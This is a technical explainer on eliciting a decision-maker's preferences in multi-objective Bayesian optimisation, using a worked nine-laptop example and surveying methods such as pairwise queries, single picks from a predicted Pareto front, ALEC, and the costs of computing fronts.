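Canal and colleagues also derived a limit on accuracy from the one-bit limit. If $d$ numbers describe a person's taste, the lowest possible mean squared error after $i$ comparisons shrinks in proportion to $2^{-2i/d}$. At best, then, the typical error halves every $d$ comparisons, so each halving takes at least ten comparisons for a person described by ten numbers.

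### Nine laptops and an error-free buyer

Suppose again that the nine weightings from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) are equally likely, so there are $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits to learn. If the buyer makes no errors, one front query showing all nine laptops identifies the weights, because each weighting has a different best laptop.

With pairs, each answer tells us which side of a cut-off the weights lie on. Take two laptops $(a, 1-a)$ and $(b, 1-b)$, where $a$ is smaller than $b$, and let $w_1$ be the buyer's weight on speed. If $w_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the slower laptop falls short on speed and has a utility of $a/w_1$. The faster one falls short on battery life and has a utility of $(1-b)/(1-w_1)$. The buyer prefers the slower laptop when

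$$\frac{a}{w_1} > \frac{1-b}{1-w_1}, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad w_1 < \frac{a}{1+a-b}.$$

The rule also holds when $w_1$ is outside that range, because the buyer then prefers whichever laptop is closer to their weights.

For neighbouring designs, $b = a + 0.1$ and the cut-off is $a/0.9$, which always falls between $a$ and $b$. We can therefore split the nine weightings at any point and search by roughly halving the set with each question. The maker first shows our buyer, whose $w_1$ is 0.3, the laptops (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). The cut-off is 0.44, so the buyer picks the first, which leaves four weightings. Comparing (0.2, 0.8) with (0.3, 0.7) leaves two, and comparing (0.3, 0.7) with (0.4, 0.6) leaves one. Seven of the nine weightings take three questions to identify, and the other two take four.

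### The same questions with a noisy buyer

We set the temperature at $T = 0.2$. To find the chance that our buyer picks each laptop from the full set, we compute $e^{U/T}$ for each one and divide by their sum, 322.1. For the last column, we repeat the calculation for all nine weightings and average the results, which gives the chance of each pick before we know anything about the buyer.

| Design (speed, battery) | Utility for our buyer | $e^{U/0.2}$ | Chance our buyer picks it | Average over nine weightings |
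|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.33 | 5.3 | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.67 | 28.0 | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| **(0.3, 0.7)** | 1.00 | 148.4 | 46.1% | 12.7% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.86 | 72.7 | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 35.6 | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.57 | 17.4 | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.43 | 8.5 | 2.6% | 12.7% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.29 | 4.2 | 1.3% | 9.9% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.6% | 5.8% |

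The entropy of the last column, which measures how unpredictable the pick is now, is 3.10 bits. If we knew the weights, the pick would still have an average entropy of 2.25 bits, so about three quarters of the entropy is noise. The difference, 0.85 bits, is how much we learn about the weights from the pick.

Suppose the choice is between laptops (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). As $w_1$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of picking the first laptop is 97%, 98%, 87%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 13%, 2% and 3%. These average 50%, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the weights would reduce that to an average of 0.51 bits, so the answer gives 0.49 bits of information about the weights. None of the 36 pairs gives more.

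The best pair to show a buyer who makes errors is different from the best pair for an error-free buyer. The halving search's first question, (0.4, 0.6) against (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.99 bits without noise but only 0.09 bits with it, because the two laptops are so similar.

Two well-chosen pairs together give slightly more information than one pick from nine. If the buyer picks (0.2, 0.8) on the first question, the best follow-up is (0.1, 0.9) against (0.6, 0.4), which adds about 0.40 bits, for a total of 0.88. The second answer adds less than the first's 0.49 bits because the two partly overlap.

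The full set does poorly because most of the designs in it are close substitutes. Our buyer is only about twice as likely to pick their favourite as the laptop next to it, (0.4, 0.6). A pair can leave out the close substitutes and show two laptops that differ in utility by several times $T$. Showing more designs therefore adds less and less information. A pick from (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) gives 0.66 bits, and a pick from the five designs with speeds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.81 bits. The remaining four designs add only 0.04 bits.

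Near misses also give us information. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, studied picks from a set when the pattern of errors depends only on which option is truly the favourite. They proved that no question can then yield more than a fixed number of bits, the channel capacity, whatever the person has answered before. If our buyer picked the right laptop 46% of the time and their errors fell evenly on the other eight, that cap would be 0.55 bits. The pick is worth 0.85 bits because the errors cluster around the favourite, so even a wrong pick indicates roughly the right part of the front.

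Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that, in their problem, pairs chosen by the knowledge gradient were about as informative as whole trade-off curves chosen at random.

### How the comparison changes with noise

$T = 0.2$ is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the result at other temperatures, with the best pair chosen again for each one.

| Temperature $T$ | Chance our buyer picks their best of nine | Pick from nine (bits) | Best pair (bits) | Pick ÷ pair |
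|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 100% | 3.17 | 0.99 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 94% | 2.77 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.90 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 27% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.2 |

With a careful buyer, one pick from all nine laptops gives about as much information as three pairwise choices. With a very erratic buyer, it gives barely more than one pairwise choice. The best pair also changes, from (0.3, 0.7) against (0.6, 0.4) at $T = 0.05$ to (0.2, 0.8) against (0.8, 0.2) at the two highest temperatures, because a more erratic buyer needs options that differ more.

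The table uses the same $T$ for both kinds of question. If people judge less carefully among nine laptops than between two, the pick belongs on a lower row than the pair, and its advantage shrinks or disappears. For example, at $T = 0.2$ for the pair and $T = 0.4$ for the full set, the pair gives about twice as much information as the pick.

### Counting one pick as several comparisons

When a buyer picks (0.3, 0.7) from nine laptops, we should treat the pick as a single choice from nine, which raises the probability of the true weighting from 11% to 40%. The buyer has, in a sense, preferred that laptop to each of the other eight, but applying the ordinary update for pairs to eight independent wins counts one noisy judgement eight times. It raises the probability to 68%, which is far more confidence than one answer can support.

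Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a similar shortcut in the training of chatbots. Developers had asked people to rank several responses, split each ranking into all its pairs, and fitted a model as if each pair were a separate answer. Zhu and colleagues proved that this estimate still converges to the truth as data accumulate, but that fitting the model to whole rankings gives a smaller error once there is enough data.

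A full ranking also gives more information than a pick. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) shows that when each person ranks $k$ items in full, the number of people needed falls by about a factor of $k$. It treats picking only the best item as a separate case. Someone who ranks nine laptops makes eight choices, the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on, while someone who picks a favourite makes only the first.

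### What makes a comparison informative

The bit counts depend on the particular list of weightings and designs. For a more general rule we can use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer determines an unknown quantity near its true value. Suppose the utility is a weighted sum, so that a person with weights $w$ prefers outcome $A$ to outcome $B$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (A-B)/T}}.$$

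A small change in the weights changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)(A-B)/T$. The Fisher information is the square of that rate divided by the variance of the answer, which is $p(1-p)$:

$$I(w) = \frac{p(1-p)\,(A-B)(A-B)^{\top}}{T^2}.$$

The information is a matrix because there are several weights. For two outcomes a given distance apart, it is highest when $p = 0.5$, where the answer is most uncertain, and an answer we could have predicted adds almost nothing. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the same formula with $T = 1$ and compares a question with a predictable answer to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

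An uncertain answer can still give little information, because the information also grows with the square of the distance between the two outcomes. A buyer whose utility is a weighted sum with equal weights is indifferent between all nine laptops, so $p = 0.5$ for every pair. Yet the information about the weight on speed is 0.25 for two neighbouring laptops, 9 for (0.2, 0.8) against (0.8, 0.2), and 16 for the two ends of the range. One of the rules from Canal and colleagues combines the two conditions by favouring a question with evenly balanced answers in the direction where the person's preferences are most uncertain.

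Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs for training a reward model, which predicts which chatbot responses people prefer, on two datasets and three language models. Two rules from classical experimental design, which maximise a summary of the Fisher information, gave the best and most stable results. Of the other rules, one chose pairs only by how close the predicted answer was to 50–50, and another only by how large the predicted difference in quality was.

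*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) gives the version of this formula for a single pick from $K$ options and uses it to learn a person's taste in generated images. The information is the covariance of the options, weighted by their chances of being picked and divided by $T^2$ to allow for noise. So we learn most from a pick when the plausible choices are far apart.

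The indifferent buyer above is equally likely to pick any of the nine laptops, and the information is 6.7, less than half the 16 from showing only the two ends. Pallone and colleagues proved a related result for their own model of noise. Suppose that when one option is the true favourite, the person's picks look like a mixture of the picks they would make if other options were the favourite. Then that option has no chance of being the favourite in the most informative question, so it is better left out.

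This doesn't contradict the earlier result, where the full set beat every single pair. A buyer with a Chebyshev utility has a favourite somewhere along the range, and showing the middle designs helps to locate it. A buyer with a weighted-sum utility wants one end or the other, or doesn't care, so the middle designs only get in the way. (For a Chebyshev utility, the formula for pairs still works if we replace $A-B$ with the rate at which the difference in utility changes as the weights change.)

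### A different formula in QUIVER

Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, prints another expression for the Fisher information of a comparison. In the notation used above, it is

$$I = \frac{\big(w \cdot (A-B)\big)^2}{T^2}\; p(1-p).$$

When a person is indifferent between A and B, $w \cdot (A-B)$ is zero, and so is this expression. Burnat concludes that a comparison tells us little near indifference, contrary to the standard result, and therefore argues for instead asking the person to adjust one outcome until both seem equally good.

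Burnat's formula is correct for learning the overall scale $s$ of the weights when their ratios are already known, not for learning the ratios. In that case, the chance of preferring $A$ depends on $s\,w \cdot (A-B)/T$, and repeating the derivation for $s$, at $s = 1$, gives the formula. The scale measures how strong the preference is compared with the noise. An indifferent person picks each option half the time whatever the scale, so their answer can't reveal it. But a small change in the ratios shifts the choice probabilities most at indifference, so the same answer is most useful for learning the ratios. QUIVER's weights always sum to 1, so only the ratios need to be learned.

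QUIVER, which divides a budget between testing designs and asking questions, doesn't use this formula to choose pairs. It draws many sets of weights from the posterior, finds the fraction $p$ under which $A$ is preferred, and asks about the pair with the highest $\min(p, 1-p)$. This value peaks at $p = 0.5$, in agreement with the standard result, but it doesn't account for the distance between the two options. Under the weighted sum that QUIVER assumes, every pair of our laptops divides the weights at $w_1 = 0.5$. All 36 pairs would therefore tie, although for an indifferent buyer the two ends are 64 times as informative as two neighbours.

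### Finding the best option with fewer judgements

Four error-free comparisons are enough for nine laptops because the utility formula links them, so an answer about two laptops also gives us information about the other seven. Without such a link, every option except the best must lose at least one comparison before we can rule it out. Finding the best of 15 unrelated options therefore takes at least 14 error-free comparisons, even though specifying which one is best takes only 3.9 bits of information.

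*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) studies pairwise comparisons in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a widely used decision method. The person says how many times better one option is than another, so an answer of "three times" can carry more than one bit. The method traditionally asks about every pair, which means 105 judgements for 15 options, and many of these compare options that clearly won't be chosen.

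Their procedure, ALEC, starts with $n$ comparisons that link all $n$ options. It estimates a score for each option from the ratios and ranks them. It then asks about the first pair not yet compared, in the order leader against second, leader against third, and so on. ALEC ranks the options again after each answer, so the leader can change. They justify comparing options directly with the leader by proving that the best single question for sharpening the estimated gap between two options is to compare those two.

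ALEC's stopping rule depends on how much loss the person will accept. With a tolerance of 5%, ALEC estimates, for each challenger, the probability that the leader's score is more than 5% below the challenger's. It adds up these probabilities and stops when the total is 10% or less, or after $2n$ further questions. The total overstates the risk when several challengers are close to the leader, which makes the rule cautious.

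In one example with seven drinks, where a full set takes 21 judgements, the first six put water in the lead. ALEC asked the person to compare water with tea and then with beer. Water was three times better each time, the total fell from 35% to 5%, and ALEC stopped after eight judgements with the same winner as the full set. (This run assumed less noise than Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend assuming in practice.)

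The simulated decision-makers had 7, 11 or 15 options and one of three levels of noise in their judgements, with 1,000 runs for each combination. At the lowest noise level, a typical judgement was off by a factor of about 1.16, and at the highest by about 1.65. The table gives the percentage of runs that found the truly best of 15 options.

| Noise | Random questions, 30 judgements | ALEC, 30 judgements | ALEC, 45 judgements | All 105 judgements |
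|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.2% | 82.1% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Medium | 61.4% | 68.2% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| High | 43.8% | 56.0% | 65.2% | 67.5% |

With 43% of the judgements, ALEC did about as well as the full set, except at high noise, where it was 2.3 points behind. It was significantly more accurate than a well-known 1987 rule by Patrick Harker in five of the nine combinations, all with at least 11 options. An improved version of Harker's rule did about as well as ALEC. A rule designed to learn all 15 scores as precisely as possible found the winner in only 77.5%, 60.6% and 47.9% of runs with 30 judgements, because it asked about options that had no chance of winning.

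With the stopping rule, ALEC needed an average of 35, 39 and 42 judgements for 15 options at three increasing noise levels. Across the problems with 11 and 15 options, the rule saved 11% to 36% of the $2n$ further questions allowed. Between 28% and 70% of the runs stopped early, and the rest went through all the allowed questions without reaching the 10% target. Among the runs that stopped early, at most 9.5% lost more than the tolerance. But when Calvo Pascual and Mazurek set the rule for less noise, that figure rose to more than 17% at the highest noise level.

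The simulated people made exactly the kind of errors that ALEC assumes, so the savings with real people could be smaller. Every rule became less accurate when the simulation rounded the judgements to the method's usual 1-to-9 scale. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say the main next step is a trial with real people that measures time and effort as well as the number of questions.

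## What is gained by letting the decision-maker pick once from a predicted front?

Suppose the laptop maker can afford only four prototypes, so it may well miss the design its buyer would like best. It starts with (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The buyer, who puts a weight of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on battery life, would choose (0.5, 0.5), with a regret of 0.29. If the maker picks the fourth prototype at random from the other six designs, the average regret falls only to 0.21, because only two of the six suit this buyer better than (0.5, 0.5).

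Ungredda and colleagues proposed asking the buyer to choose before the maker spends the last of the money. The maker uses surrogates to predict how the designs it hasn't built would perform, and shows the buyer the whole predicted front. If the predictions are good, the buyer picks (0.3, 0.7), the maker builds it as the fourth prototype, and the regret is zero.

Gaps between tested designs widen quickly with more objectives. In *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front*, Jiang, Huang and Li (2026) note that covering a front with ten objectives takes 220 points even with only three divisions per objective, while a project with expensive tests can often run only a few hundred in total. They think such a search is unlikely to get close to the front, and the decision-maker will use only one design anyway. So they neither approximate the whole front nor ask for preferences, and instead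 look for the single design closest to an ideal point that is best on every objective. They report better results than methods that aim for the whole front. But a balanced design suits people with balanced tastes. Among our nine laptops it would be (0.5, 0.5), and always recommending that laptop leaves an average regret of 0.28 over the nine weightings.

### The method

The search begins with ParEGO, an algorithm Joshua Knowles published in 2006. ParEGO draws random weights and uses the Chebyshev utility to turn each tested design's scores into one number. It fits a Gaussian process to those numbers and tests the design with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a design is predicted to beat the best one so far, counting a shortfall as zero. It then repeats the process with new random weights each time, which spreads the tests along the front.

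The search pauses when $p$ tests remain. The method fits a separate Gaussian process to each objective and runs NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, on the predictions for 300 generations of 100 designs, which gives a dense predicted front. The decision-maker picks a point on it. The method then finds the Chebyshev weights that would make that point the best one and chooses the last $p$ tests by expected improvement with those weights fixed.

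If one of the last tests finds a design that dominates the picked point, the decision-maker doesn't need to choose again. Otherwise, they choose from the tested designs.

### Reading weights from one pick

Ungredda and colleagues minimise their objectives and multiply each one by its weight, so the largest product decides how bad an option is. At the best point the products are equal, which gives

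$$\frac{\text{weight}_i}{\text{weight}_j} = \frac{f_j}{f_i}.$$

Someone who picks a cost of 2 and a delay of 8 must put four times as much weight on cost as on delay. When higher scores are better and the weights divide the scores, the ratio inverts to $w_i / w_j = y_i / y_j$. This is the earlier rule, in which each weight is the point's score on that objective divided by the sum of its scores. If our buyer picks a predicted laptop at (0.33, 0.77), the weights are 0.33 / 1.10 = 0.3 on speed and 0.77 / 1.10 = 0.7 on battery life.

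The formula always returns one set of weights, even when many sets fit the pick. *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) shows that a range of weights leads to the same end point of a front. If the predicted front stops at (0.3, 0.7) because the surrogate predicts no laptop with a longer battery life, everyone whose weight on speed is 0.3 or less picks the laptop at that point. The formula gives all of them weights of (0.3, 0.7), even a buyer whose weights are (0.1, 0.9). This does no harm if 0.7 really is the longest achievable battery life, but if it isn't, the last tests will not target a longer one.

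Gaps in a front have the same effect. In *What Weights Work for You?*, Li and Yao (2017) use the formula to aim an automatic search at thinly covered parts of a front. They also note that several sets of weights can lead to the same solution when the front is in pieces. If nobody could build the three middle laptops, every buyer with a weight on speed between 0.22 and 0.50 would pick (0.3, 0.7).

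*Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, a 2022 follow-up by Ungredda, Branke and colleagues, deals with this by keeping all the weights that fit the person's pick. The method draws many random sets of weights, finds the best point on the displayed front under each set, and discards the sets for which that isn't the point the person picked. If our buyer picks (0.3, 0.7) from all nine laptops, every weight on speed between 0.22 and 0.33 remains. The search then replaces ParEGO with Astudillo and Frazier's rule, which averages the expected improvement over the remaining weights.

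### What the simulations found

The 2021 experiments used three problems, each with two objectives and two design variables: one whose front is in two separate pieces, the same problem without the gap, and a standard test function called POL. In each run, a simulated person with random Chebyshev weights always picked their true favourite. Ungredda and colleagues compared their method with running ParEGO to the end and letting the person choose from the evaluated designs. Asking the person to pick from the predicted front one evaluation before the end gave significantly lower regret on the two versions of the first problem, and the results for POL looked similar. Asking two evaluations before the end made little further difference, except on POL.

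That comparison slightly favours asking early, because the person may see two sets of options instead of one. In the 2022 version, the person picks once from the predicted front and the algorithm then recommends a single design, so both methods use one pick. Ungredda and colleagues tested this version on the problem with the gap, two standard test functions and the design of a rocket injector, which aims to keep two temperatures and a distance low. Two of the four problems had three objectives. With a budget of 100 tests after six to ten initial ones, asking early was significantly better than asking at the end on all four problems, over a broad range of times for the early question.

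On the problem with the gap, asking after 80 of 100 tests brought the regret almost as low as running 200 tests and asking at the end. Jiang and colleagues give 20 hours as the time to evaluate one vehicle design. At that rate, running 100 fewer tests would save about 12 weeks of computing. The gain was smaller on the other problems, and 20 runs per problem is a small sample.

### When nobody can build the picked design

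The person picks from predictions, so they may choose an outcome that can't be achieved. This is more likely than the surrogate's average error suggests, because NSGA-II searches thousands of predictions and keeps the best, including some that look good only because the surrogate was wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Offline Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when a search enters regions with little data, where predictions can be unrealistically good.

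Ungredda and colleagues use the picked point only as a direction and don't promise that it is attainable. They run the last tests to look for that point or something better, and the final answer is always a design that can be built. Whether the direction is right depends on the kind of error in the predicted front.

If the predictions are too high by the same proportion everywhere, the pick still lies in the right direction. The laptop our buyer picked, at (0.33, 0.77), is 10% better on both objectives than the best the maker can build in that direction, but the formula gives the true weights, and the search ends at (0.3, 0.7).

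An error in one place is worse. Suppose the surrogate is right about everything except one laptop, which it wrongly predicts at (0.5, 0.75). That predicted point dominates (0.3, 0.7), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), so the display omits all three, including the buyer's true favourite. The buyer picks the wrongly predicted point, which would have a utility of 1.07. The formula gives weights of (0.4, 0.6), the search ends at the laptop with scores of (0.4, 0.6), and the regret is 0.14.

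The 2022 version handles this better, though not perfectly. It finds the weights that would lead someone to pick the phantom from the displayed front, which are all weights on speed between 0.21 and 0.56. The buyer's true weight is in that range, so the inference is less precise but correct. The method would still recommend (0.4, 0.6), which has the highest expected utility over the range. The 2021 version's second look is useful here, because the buyer would spot (0.3, 0.7) among the tested designs if the maker had built it.

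Lyu and colleagues consider the harder case where no further tests are possible. They give each design pessimistic scores as well as predicted ones, and a design dominates another only if it does at least as well on both sets. Suppose the phantom's scores are uncertain by 0.2 each, so its pessimistic scores are (0.3, 0.55), while the surrogate's uncertainty about (0.3, 0.7) is close to zero. The phantom's pessimistic battery life is lower, so it no longer dominates (0.3, 0.7), the buyer's favourite, which stays on the front. A buyer who saw only the predicted scores would still pick the phantom, so a front query would probably need to show the pessimistic scores too. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this, because their method involves no decision-maker.

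### When to ask

Asking early leaves more tests to make use of the answer, but the person has to choose from a less accurate front. In the 2021 experiments with 100 tests, it was best to ask about 20 tests before the end on all three problems. With 40 tests, it was best to ask one test before the end. After 80 tests on a problem with two design variables, the surrogates are accurate enough for the pick to reveal roughly the right weights. After about 20 tests they often aren't, and the wrong weights then send all the remaining tests in a poor direction.

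The 2022 experiments tested this explanation by giving the algorithm the person's true weights at the moment of asking in some runs, instead of having it infer them from a pick. Asking as early as possible worked best in those runs, so the only reason to wait is to get a better predicted front. When the algorithm had to infer the weights from a pick, asking very early on the problem with the gap was substantially worse than waiting until the end.

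The gain also depends on the total budget. With 20 tests, asking early helped little because the surrogates never became accurate. With 200, there was a small gain on some problems. With a very large budget, the gain should disappear, since the tested designs would cover the front so densely that the person could find their favourite among them.

The advice to ask after 80% of the budget therefore isn't a general rule. A problem with twenty design variables would probably need more tests before its predicted front was worth showing. *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda and Branke, 2023) lets the algorithm decide when to ask, though its questions are pairwise comparisons.

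### When the person's utility isn't Chebyshev

Ungredda and colleagues also simulated people whose true utility was a weighted sum, while the method still assumed a Chebyshev utility. In 2021, asking one test before the end still helped, though slightly less. (According to the captions, the 2021 timing runs also used these people, so the best moments above come from a method with the wrong utility formula.)

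It makes sense that the benefit survived, because the inferred Chebyshev weights make the chosen point the best one, whatever the person's reasons for choosing it. The search therefore heads towards that point. For example, a buyer with a weighted-sum utility and weights of (0.3, 0.7) would pick (0.1, 0.9) from the nine laptops. The formula would then give Chebyshev weights of (0.1, 0.9), which misdescribe the buyer's preferences but still lead to the right laptop.

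The 2022 results were less favorable. The wrong formula led to substantially worse designs, and on two of the four problems, asking earlier was not significantly better than asking at the end. One likely reason is that the algorithm made the final recommendation using its own wrong formula, whereas in 2021 the person could choose from the tested designs.

Ungredda and colleagues therefore tried a version that considers both formulas and gives each a probability based on how well it explains the pick. The score for a formula is the share of random weights that would have led to that pick. Suppose a buyer picks the laptop at one end of the range, (0.1, 0.9). Half of the random weights lead to that pick under the weighted sum, but only one in nine under the Chebyshev formula, so the probability of the weighted sum rises from 50% to 82%. If the buyer picks (0.3, 0.7) instead, the weighted sum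 is ruled out, because no unequal weights make that laptop the best choice under it.

With this mixture, asking early improved the result on all four problems, even though the simulated people had weighted-sum utilities. The gain was smaller than with the correct formula alone, because a method that allows for more kinds of people can't narrow its search as much. Real people may follow neither formula, a case the tests don't cover.

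### Does a longer menu cost the person more?

Ungredda and colleagues believe that picking from a large predicted front takes hardly more effort than picking from the few designs found at the end, though they didn't measure this. With two objectives, perhaps three, a person can look at the plotted front and see which region interests them, so the number of points matters little.

With two objectives, a person can plausibly choose from the whole front, because it is a curve along which one objective is traded steadily for the other. They can find the region they prefer without reading a hundred pairs of numbers. With three objectives the front is a surface, which is harder to read on a screen, and with more than three no single plot shows it.

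The bigger gap in the evidence is that the simulated people always picked their true favourite, and the 2022 method assumes that real people will too. Under the choice model with $T = 0.2$, our buyer picks the right laptop from nine only 46% of the time. If the maker delivers whichever laptop the buyer picks, the average regret is 0.16. That is still much lower than the 0.29 from giving this buyer the balanced laptop without asking, so even one unreliable answer is useful. But the method asks only once, so it can't correct a mistake with a second answer, and the gains from the simulations are probably too high for people who make mistakes.

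Adding more picks wouldn't help unless the method also allowed for errors. For several picks, the 2022 paper suggests keeping only the weights that fit all of them. If a person picked (0.3, 0.7) and later picked (0.4, 0.6) from the same nine laptops, no weights would remain.

### Versions that ask more than once

Hakanen and Knowles presented an interactive version of ParEGO before the single-pick method, in *On using decision maker preferences with ParEGO* (2017). The decision-maker gives a preferred range for each objective instead of a favourite point. After each batch of tests, they see a few representative designs and can change the ranges. Hakanen and Knowles considered narrowing the weights after each pick, as Steuer and Choo did in 1983, but rejected this because a decision-maker who changes their mind can't return to a part of the front that the method has eliminated.

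Hakanen and Knowles demonstrated the method on a made-up river valley with a fishery, a city and four objectives, and invented the stakeholders' requests themselves. A citizen first asked for city water with 3.3 to 4.0 mg of dissolved oxygen per litre and a tax rise of $3 to $5 per $1,000 of property value. After 20 tests, the results showed that the water could reach only about 3.45 mg per litre, with a tax rise of more than $9. The citizen then accepted a tax rise of $5 to $7, and the next batch contained two designs with a tax rise of $5.70 and more than 3.3 mg per litre. The impossible request did no lasting damage because the citizen could revise it after seeing real results. The example did not compare the method with any other.

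*Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO* (Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) returns to asking the person to pick a favourite, but they now pick repeatedly during the search, and from the best designs tested so far instead of from a predicted front. They can no longer pick a predicted point that no design can achieve, but the options they see have the same gaps that the predicted front was meant to fill.

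Both algorithms, TRIPE and WAPE, start with a spread of tests and an ordinary ParEGO run. TRIPE then divides the space of design settings into triangles with the tested designs at the corners. It tests the centres of the triangles around the favourite and some nearby points outside them, then asks the decision-maker again. WAPE, which stays closer to ParEGO, takes the weights that belong to the favourite, multiplies each by a random number between 0.95 and 1.05, and rescales them to sum to 1. It creates five sets of weights this way and runs one ParEGO test with each before asking again.

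These steps are small. If our buyer's favourite so far is (0.3, 0.7), the new weights on speed all lie between 0.28 and 0.32, which is fine because the search is already in the right place. If the favourite is (0.5, 0.5), the weight on speed needs at least nine rounds, or 45 tests, to reach 0.3, assuming each test lands where its weights point. One pick from a good predicted front could move it there in a single step. A range wider than 0.95 to 1.05 would also move the weights faster, but would make the search less focused.

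Heidari and colleagues tested WAPE and TRIPE on one standard problem with two objectives and three, five or nine design variables, and counted each question as equal to one test. WAPE had lower regret than both TRIPE and Hakanen and Knowles's method. With five or more design variables, TRIPE stopped improving with more tests. They didn't compare against a single pick, so the results don't show how much the second and later picks add. Yang and colleagues combine the two ideas by having the decision-maker pick repeatedly from hypothetical fronts.

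## What does it cost to compute a front worth showing?

The work needed to produce a front limits how often a method can show one. A method that asks for one pick needs only one front, but a method that asks after every test needs a new front each time. To produce a front, the method must test enough real designs to make its predictions trustworthy, search the surrogate models for the best predicted trade-offs, and, if it could show any of several fronts, decide which one to show.

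### Testing real designs

When tests are slow, they take up nearly all of the time needed to compute a front. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 200 tests. At 20 hours per vehicle design, running 200 tests one at a time would take 167 days.

Even 200 tests may not be enough to compute a front worth showing. Jiang and colleagues compared methods by hypervolume, the volume of objective space that a set of designs dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. A set scores well if it lies close to the true front and spreads along it. Their own method beat the others on at least two of six problems with three objectives and at least five of six with ten, even though it searches for a single balanced design. With ten objectives, the methods designed to cover the front made so little progress towards it that ignoring coverage worked better.

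Choosing what to test next also takes time. Some rules choose the design that should add the most hypervolume. With three or five objectives, no method took longer than 98 seconds per choice, but with ten, one hypervolume rule took about half an hour and another took more than three hours. Those times are tolerable when each test takes 20 hours, but they would make up nearly all the total time with the 11-second wastewater simulation.

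A single point on the front can also take many tests. Yang and colleagues try 20 combinations of training settings to find the best accuracy at a given privacy level. For the wastewater plant, Hartikainen and Ojalehto needed about three days to find 195 points. That is enough time for about 23,500 simulations at 11 seconds each, or about 120 per point.

### Searching the surrogate models

Once the tests are done, computing a dense predicted front takes little time. The one-pick method runs NSGA-II on the surrogates for 300 generations of 100 candidates, which makes 30,000 predictions per objective. A Gaussian process predicts a score by adding up one weighted term for each test, so after 100 tests the whole run needs about 3 million multiplications per objective. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, whereas simulating 30,000 vehicle designs would take 68 years.

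NSGA-II must also sort the candidates by dominance. In each generation it pools the 100 old candidates with 100 new ones, ranks them, and keeps the best 100. The simple way to rank $N$ candidates on $m$ objectives, comparing every pair on every objective, takes on the order of $mN^2$ steps. *Merge Non-Dominated Sorting Algorithm for Many-Objective Optimization* (2018) gives $mN^3$ for NSGA, the predecessor of NSGA-II. According to *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022), sorting takes the most computation of any part of choosing the survivors. Still, 200 candidates form only 19,900 pairs, so 300 generations with two objectives take about 12 million comparisons.

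We can compute the front faster if we don't need the full ranking. With two objectives, we can sort the laptops from fastest to slowest and go down the list, keeping each one whose battery life beats the best so far. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) gives the growth in steps as $N \log N$ for two or three objectives and $N \log^{m-1} N$ for four or more. Because the logarithm is raised to a power, the second method can take more steps than comparing every pair. With 200 candidates and five objectives, it takes about 3,400 steps per candidate, against 1,000 for comparing every pair (ignoring constant factors).

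### Choosing which front to show

The one-pick method shows the front that its surrogates predict, so it has nothing to choose. A method that can show hypothetical fronts, such as Yang and colleagues', has to choose among them. Choosing the one with the highest knowledge gradient requires, for every front on the shortlist, a new search for the best recommendation after each answer the person might give. Ungredda and Branke point out that scoring a pair takes only two such searches, because a pair has two possible answers. A front of $q$ points takes $q$ searches.

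Suppose the method represents the posterior by 1,000 sampled sets of weights and has 100 designs it might recommend. After each imagined answer, it averages the utility of every design over all the samples, which takes about 100,000 multiplications. Scoring a pair, which has two possible answers, therefore takes 200,000 multiplications, and scoring a 100-point front takes 10 million, fifty times as many. The total also depends on the length of the shortlist. Scoring 50 candidate fronts takes 500 million multiplications, while scoring all 4,950 pairs of the 100 designs takes about a billion.

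Yang and colleagues use sampling to avoid going through every point on a curve. They draw weights from the posterior, simulate the pick a person with those weights would make, record how much the pick raises the expected utility of the best recommendation, and average over many simulated picks. The update for each pick is also quick, because it keeps the same sampled weights and multiplies each one's share by its chance of producing that pick. Sampling adds random error to the scores, and after many answers the estimate may rest on the few samples that still fit.

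### How the costs grow with more objectives

A common way to cover a front is to solve one problem for each set of weights on an even grid. If weights move in steps of one tenth, a grid point is a way to share ten tenths among $m$ objectives, and there are

$$\binom{10+m-1}{m-1}$$

of them. The last column of the table assumes, generously, that each set of weights takes a single 20-hour test.

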